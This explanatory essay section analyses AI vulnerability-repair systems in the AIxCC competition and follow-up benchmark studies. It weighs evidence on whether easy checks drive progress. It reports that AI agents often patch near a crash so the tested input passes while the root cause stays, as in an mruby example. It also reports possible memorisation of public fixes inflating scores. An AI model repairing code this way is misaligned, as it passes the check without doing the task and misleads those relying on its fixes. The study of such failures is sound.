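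A PoV did not guarantee a correct verdict either, since Team Atlanta's system matched PoVs to two of the false warnings. A PoV proves that a crash exists, but deciding whether a warning describes that crash takes a separate judgment.

Suppose a static-analysis tool falsely warns that line 12 of the example program with `store_name` frees the same memory twice. The crash report for the 20-byte input also lists line 12, because the harness calls `store_name` from there. A system that accepted any warning whose location appeared in a crash report would confirm this one. In the competition, at least four of the five false warnings concerned challenges that also contained a planted flaw, so a real bug was often nearby to cause this confusion.

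At first sight, the results count against the thesis, because the systems that relied on a model's opinion, the least reliable evidence, earned the most points for their verdicts. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 9.7 points and Shellphish 8.5, while no team that relied on PoVs earned more than 6.2.

The sample is too small to support much, however. A system that called every warning true would have got eight right. 42-b3yond-6ug got ten right, so it must have rejected at least two false warnings, and Shellphish got nine, so it must have rejected at least one. Flipping a coin for each of the 13 warnings would get ten or more right about 5% of the time, and nine or more about 13% of the time. With several teams competing, one might well have got such a score by luck.

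System failures also affected the comparison. Seven warnings arrived in phase 2 of the competition's seven phases, and the other six in phases 6 and 7. By then, Trail of Bits' and Theori's systems had stopped making progress. Theori answered seven warnings, which may be all that arrived while its system was working. Lacrosse also relied on a model's opinion, but its system was largely inactive after the early phases.

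### Linking crashes, patches and warnings

Bundles offer another comparison. A system can test whether a PoV and a patch belong together by re-running the input on the patched program. It has no similar test for whether a patch and a written warning concern the same flaw. The thesis predicts more mistakes in the patch–warning bundles, and there were more:

| What the bundle linked | Right | Submitted |
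|---|---|---|
| PoV and patch | 79 | 85 |
| PoV, patch and warning | 10 | 10 |
| PoV and warning | 1 | 1 |
| Patch and warning | 1 | 3 |

Three bundles is a very small sample, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce. If patch–warning bundles failed as rarely as PoV–patch bundles, the probability of at least two of the three failing would be only about 1.4%.

But both failures came from all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, and a third of that team's PoV–patch bundles also failed. At that rate, two bundles would both fail one time in nine. Only one of the competition's eight wrong bundles was a mismatch, so at least one of these two may have linked the right items and still failed.

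A patch written without a PoV has missed the most useful test before submission. In an analysis of the scoreboard soon after the final, Team Atlanta put its overall accuracy at 91% and Theori's at 44%, and attributed the gap to Theori's submission of patches that no PoV had confirmed. That can explain only part of the gap, because Theori's PoVs were also less accurate, at 62% compared with Team Atlanta's 100%.

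All 11 bundles that linked a warning to a PoV, with or without a patch, were right. This suggests that a crash helps a system link a warning to the right flaw. But eight of the 11 were Team Atlanta's, and the team got only six SARIF verdicts right. These counts conflict unless one warning could appear in several bundles.

### Flaws with uninformative crash reports

Timeouts and other bugs vary in how much a failed check reveals about the cause, which is slightly different from how strong the check is. An infinite loop exceeds the time limit on every run, but the crash report does not identify the faulty line as it does for a buffer overflow.

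Eleven of the 23 planted Java flaws exhaust time or memory. For six of these, neither the finalists nor the two laboratory agents produced a correct patch. Of the other twelve, only one had no correct patch, a hidden piece of code that crashes the whole Java virtual machine. The laboratory agents had a PoV for each of these flaws, so a missing crashing input does not explain their failures.

Four of the six are infinite loops and one is an integer overflow. The last is a regular expression, a pattern for matching text, that takes far too long on certain inputs. For example, the pattern `(a+)+b` matches a run of the letter a followed by a b. Given 30 a's and no b, a simple matching program may try all 2^29 (about 500 million) ways of dividing the a's into groups before it gives up. To repair such a flaw, an agent has to work out the worst input for the pattern and write a faster pattern that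 accepts the same text. Zhang and colleagues say that agents cannot do this reliably and suggest combining agents with existing tools that analyse regular expressions.

According to Zhang and colleagues, current repair systems rely heavily on the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program stopped. For a timeout or a crash of the Java virtual machine, the trace is little help in finding the bug.

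The pattern is clear, but the evidence is narrow. Four of the six flaws were in PDFBox and two were in POI, so they may share some other difficulty. They may also be harder for people to repair. Part of the result depends on the reviewers' decision to reject fixed limits as repairs for infinite loops.

Three flaws in the Mongoose web server show that a crash report can also mislead. Mongoose combines many source files into one large file for the compiler, but markers in that file make the crash reports list the original files instead of the combined one. The laboratory agents patched the files listed in the reports and missed the combined file. At least one finalist repaired two of the three flaws.

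Wei's five properties and Karpathy's three cover how a check grades an answer, but not whether it helps anyone find a better one. A timeout can score well on agreement, speed and accuracy and still give a repair system little information about what to fix. The Java results are not really evidence for the thesis if it covers only grading. If it also covers diagnostic information, its supporters need to add that to their definition of a verifiable task.

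### The challenges without harnesses

The five unscored challenges could have provided a more direct comparison because they used the same kind of software as the scored ones. Some teams had prepared for them. For example, Sheng and colleagues' system had a `generate_fuzzer` strategy in which a language model wrote the missing harness.

But Zhang and colleagues' counts leave these challenges out. Even if they were included, a low number of findings would have been hard to interpret because the challenges carried no points.

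### One set of patches under several checks

Shen and colleagues at the University of Maryland ran each repair system on every flaw, then graded the same patches with increasingly strict checks.

The 213 tasks come from old, reproducible flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. The proper repair for each flaw is in a function that does not appear in the crash report, so a system cannot find the right place just by reading the report. Each flaw was moved into a newer version of its project, and the surrounding code was rewritten without changing what it did, so a model could not simply repeat the original patch from memory. Each task also has a correct reference patch written by hand.

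To test the patches, they fuzzed each flawed program for 20 minutes. In the first half, the fuzzer followed the path of the original crashing input and then branched away from it. In the second half, it explored more widely. The researchers kept inputs that crashed the flawed program but not the reference version, and harmless inputs that crashed neither. A correct patch had to:

1. stop every crashing input;
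2. cause no new sanitizer errors on the harmless inputs;
3. produce the same output as the reference version on those inputs;
4. pass every project test that the reference version passed.

The table gives the results for five systems and the average for all eleven. The average in the middle column is calculated from Shen and colleagues' figures.

| System | Stopped the original crash | Stopped all related crashes | Passed every check |
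|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| Team Atlanta's system | 92.0% | 70.9% | 48.4% |
| Trail of Bits' system | 72.3% | 58.2% | 42.7% |
| Theori's system | 46.5% | 39.9% | 29.6% |
| Average of all eleven | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

About 45% of the patches that stopped the original crash failed the full set of checks, close to the 38% and 46% that Zhang and colleagues judged wrong by reading patches. The agreement is reassuring but partly luck, because Shen and colleagues chose flaws that are hard to locate and Zhang and colleagues combined three runs.

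Shen and colleagues' figures also give a rough idea of how many wrong patches a check like the competition's would accept. AIxCC used many crashing inputs and functional tests, but did not compare the patched program's outputs with those of a correct version. When Shen and colleagues removed only the output comparison, the average share of tasks solved rose by 8.1 points, to about 53%. So roughly one in seven patches that passed the remaining checks changed the program's normal behaviour. AIxCC's crashing inputs came from teams and organisers instead of a dedicated fuzzing run, so its rate of wrong patches could be higher or lower.

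Even the strictest check missed some errors. The researchers read patches that had passed every check and found that about 7% of Codex's and of Team Atlanta's left part of the root cause in place. The researchers received gifts from OpenAI, whose model ranks first in the results, but they have published the benchmark and code so others can repeat the test.

### Where the wrong patches went wrong

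Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the original crash but failed a stricter check, 41 added a check near where the program crashed without fixing the cause. Shen and colleagues illustrate this with a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby programming language.

mruby first compiles a program into simple instructions, which a virtual machine then runs. If a method call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a single array, and the virtual machine expects to receive one. For one kind of assignment, the compiler compared the number of arguments with the wrong limit and left 15 of them unpacked. The virtual machine then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it should not have touched.

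The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. An AI agent instead made the virtual machine check that the value was an array before using it. The original input no longer crashed the program, so the patch passed. But if the first argument is an array, the program treats it as the whole argument list and gives a wrong answer without an error. Similar assignments to other types of data can still crash the program.

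A system that aimed only to stop the crash it could test would be expected to do this, but it could also happen because the crash report draws attention to the wrong part of the program. Raising Codex's budget from $5 to $25 per task increased the share solved only from 59.2% to 61.5%, and two other agents improved by about as little. This fits the claim that extra attempts help only if a system can tell which ones are right, although the agents may simply have stopped once the crash was gone.

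### Does this support the thesis?

Shen and colleagues' results seem to strongly support the idea that systems do better where the checks are stronger. Agents had the original crashing input, but not the related inputs or the reference patch. They nearly always achieved the result they could test, and often failed on the ones they could not.

But part of this result is automatic. Each extra check can only reject patches, so scores had to stay level or fall as checks were added. Stopping one crash is also easier than repairing its cause and preserving everything else the program does. Systems that were improving in general would produce the same pattern, because they would reach the easier goals first.

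Comparing the individual checks is a little fairer. On average, patches passed the project's tests in 79.9% of tasks and the output comparison in 75.5%. The agents could presumably have run most of the tests, since these were part of the projects, but they had no reference version for comparing outputs. If being able to run a check made a large difference, the gap should be much wider than 4.4 points. But the two checks cover different behaviour, and some agents may not have run the tests.

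Progress between models is closer to the subject of the thesis. Shen and colleagues ran a weaker and a stronger model from each of three companies in OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The last column is calculated from their results.

| Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed every check | Share of crash-stopping patches that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 44% |
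| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 57% |

In all three pairs, the stronger model's crash-stopping patches were more often correct, so the stronger models were better at the part the agents could not fully check, and not just at stopping the crash. The stronger OpenAI model gained 16 points on complete repairs and only two on stopping the crash, where there was little room to improve. GPT-5's results do give the thesis some support, because it stopped nearly every crash but still failed on most complete repairs.

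This evidence counts against a strict version of the thesis, that progress happens only where there is an easy check. It is compatible with a weaker version, that easy checks merely speed up progress. AI companies may also have trained the newer models against hidden tests as strict as these. The table is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because it has only three pairs and the models within them differ in size.

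The finalists' systems give another reason to doubt that more checking always produces better patches. Team Atlanta's system used several agents, the project's tests and a model that judged each repair, and the researchers let it spend up to $20 per task instead of $5. Of its patches that stopped the crash, 53% passed every check. The figure was 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenHands and 52% for Claude Opus 4.8, the two models on which the researchers ran Team Atlanta's system.

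The competition gave Team Atlanta's system advantages that it lacked in Shen and colleagues' evaluation, such as crashes that its own fuzzers had found. Shen and colleagues also blame designs that suited older models, such as a Team Atlanta agent that could change only one function per patch. Trail of Bits' system produced no patch in 23.5% of tasks because it failed to retrieve the relevant code. Theori's system stopped whenever a patch failed to apply and no earlier patch was active.

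### Easy checks and published answers

Tasks that are easy to check often have published answers. Researchers building a benchmark of security flaws need crashes they can reproduce, so they take them from public archives. Those archives usually include the developers' patches, which models may have seen in training.

Shen and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in SEC-bench, an earlier benchmark of 300 repair tasks that tests each patch against a single crashing input. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of them. The researchers then measured how similar the patches were to the developers' originals, including the code around each change but ignoring comments and differences in wording. On average, about 25% of the patches from three coding agents were similar enough to count as probable memorisation. When the same three models had no agent tools and saw only the relevant code, the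 figure was 11%.

A patch can resemble the developers' patch without having been memorised. If a function lacks a length check, two programmers will probably add the same line in the same place. An agent that can explore the whole project and run the program may also find the right repair more often, which would make its patches more similar to the developers'. But the researchers cannot see what the companies trained on, so they cannot tell memorised patches from ones the systems worked out themselves.

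If memorisation is common, it helps most on tasks that come with both a crash and a public fix. This would make AI look better at easily checked tasks even if the checks made no difference. The competition's planted flaws avoid much of this problem, but the organisers modelled many of them on old flaws that have public patches.

### When stricter checks disagree

A stricter check may also reject correct answers. AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 repair tasks, tests patches on extra crashing inputs from fuzzing, then compares the internal state of the patched program's functions with that of a correct version. Shen and colleagues argue that the comparison is too strict because two correct programs can work differently internally.

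Shen and colleagues compare only the program's final output, because two correct patches can behave differently inside a function. For example, one patch might make `store_name` reject any name longer than 16 bytes, while another makes the code that calls it reject those names. Users get the same error message either way, but the second version never calls `store_name` with a long name, so comparing what happens inside that function could mark one of the patches as wrong. Shen and colleagues checked all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and judged all of them wrong.

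Correctness is often harder to establish outside security. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an audit of 877 patches from three AI systems for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports that uses tests to judge each repair. All the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, but 68 failed when the auditors ran the rest of the developers' tests. The auditors also generated new tests to compare each patched program with the official repair, and these flagged 260 patches for behaving differently.

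Only 45 patches appeared in both groups, so the two checks mostly caught different problems. Together they raised doubts about 283 patches, or 32%. The auditors examined 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and four correct, but could not decide about the other 51. A difference from the official repair may be a bug or a harmless implementation choice.

Software can misread the results of a check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* also describes a review of the software that reads SWE-bench's test logs. Correcting that software changed the verdicts on 79 patches in the Verified set, even though the patches and tests stayed the same.
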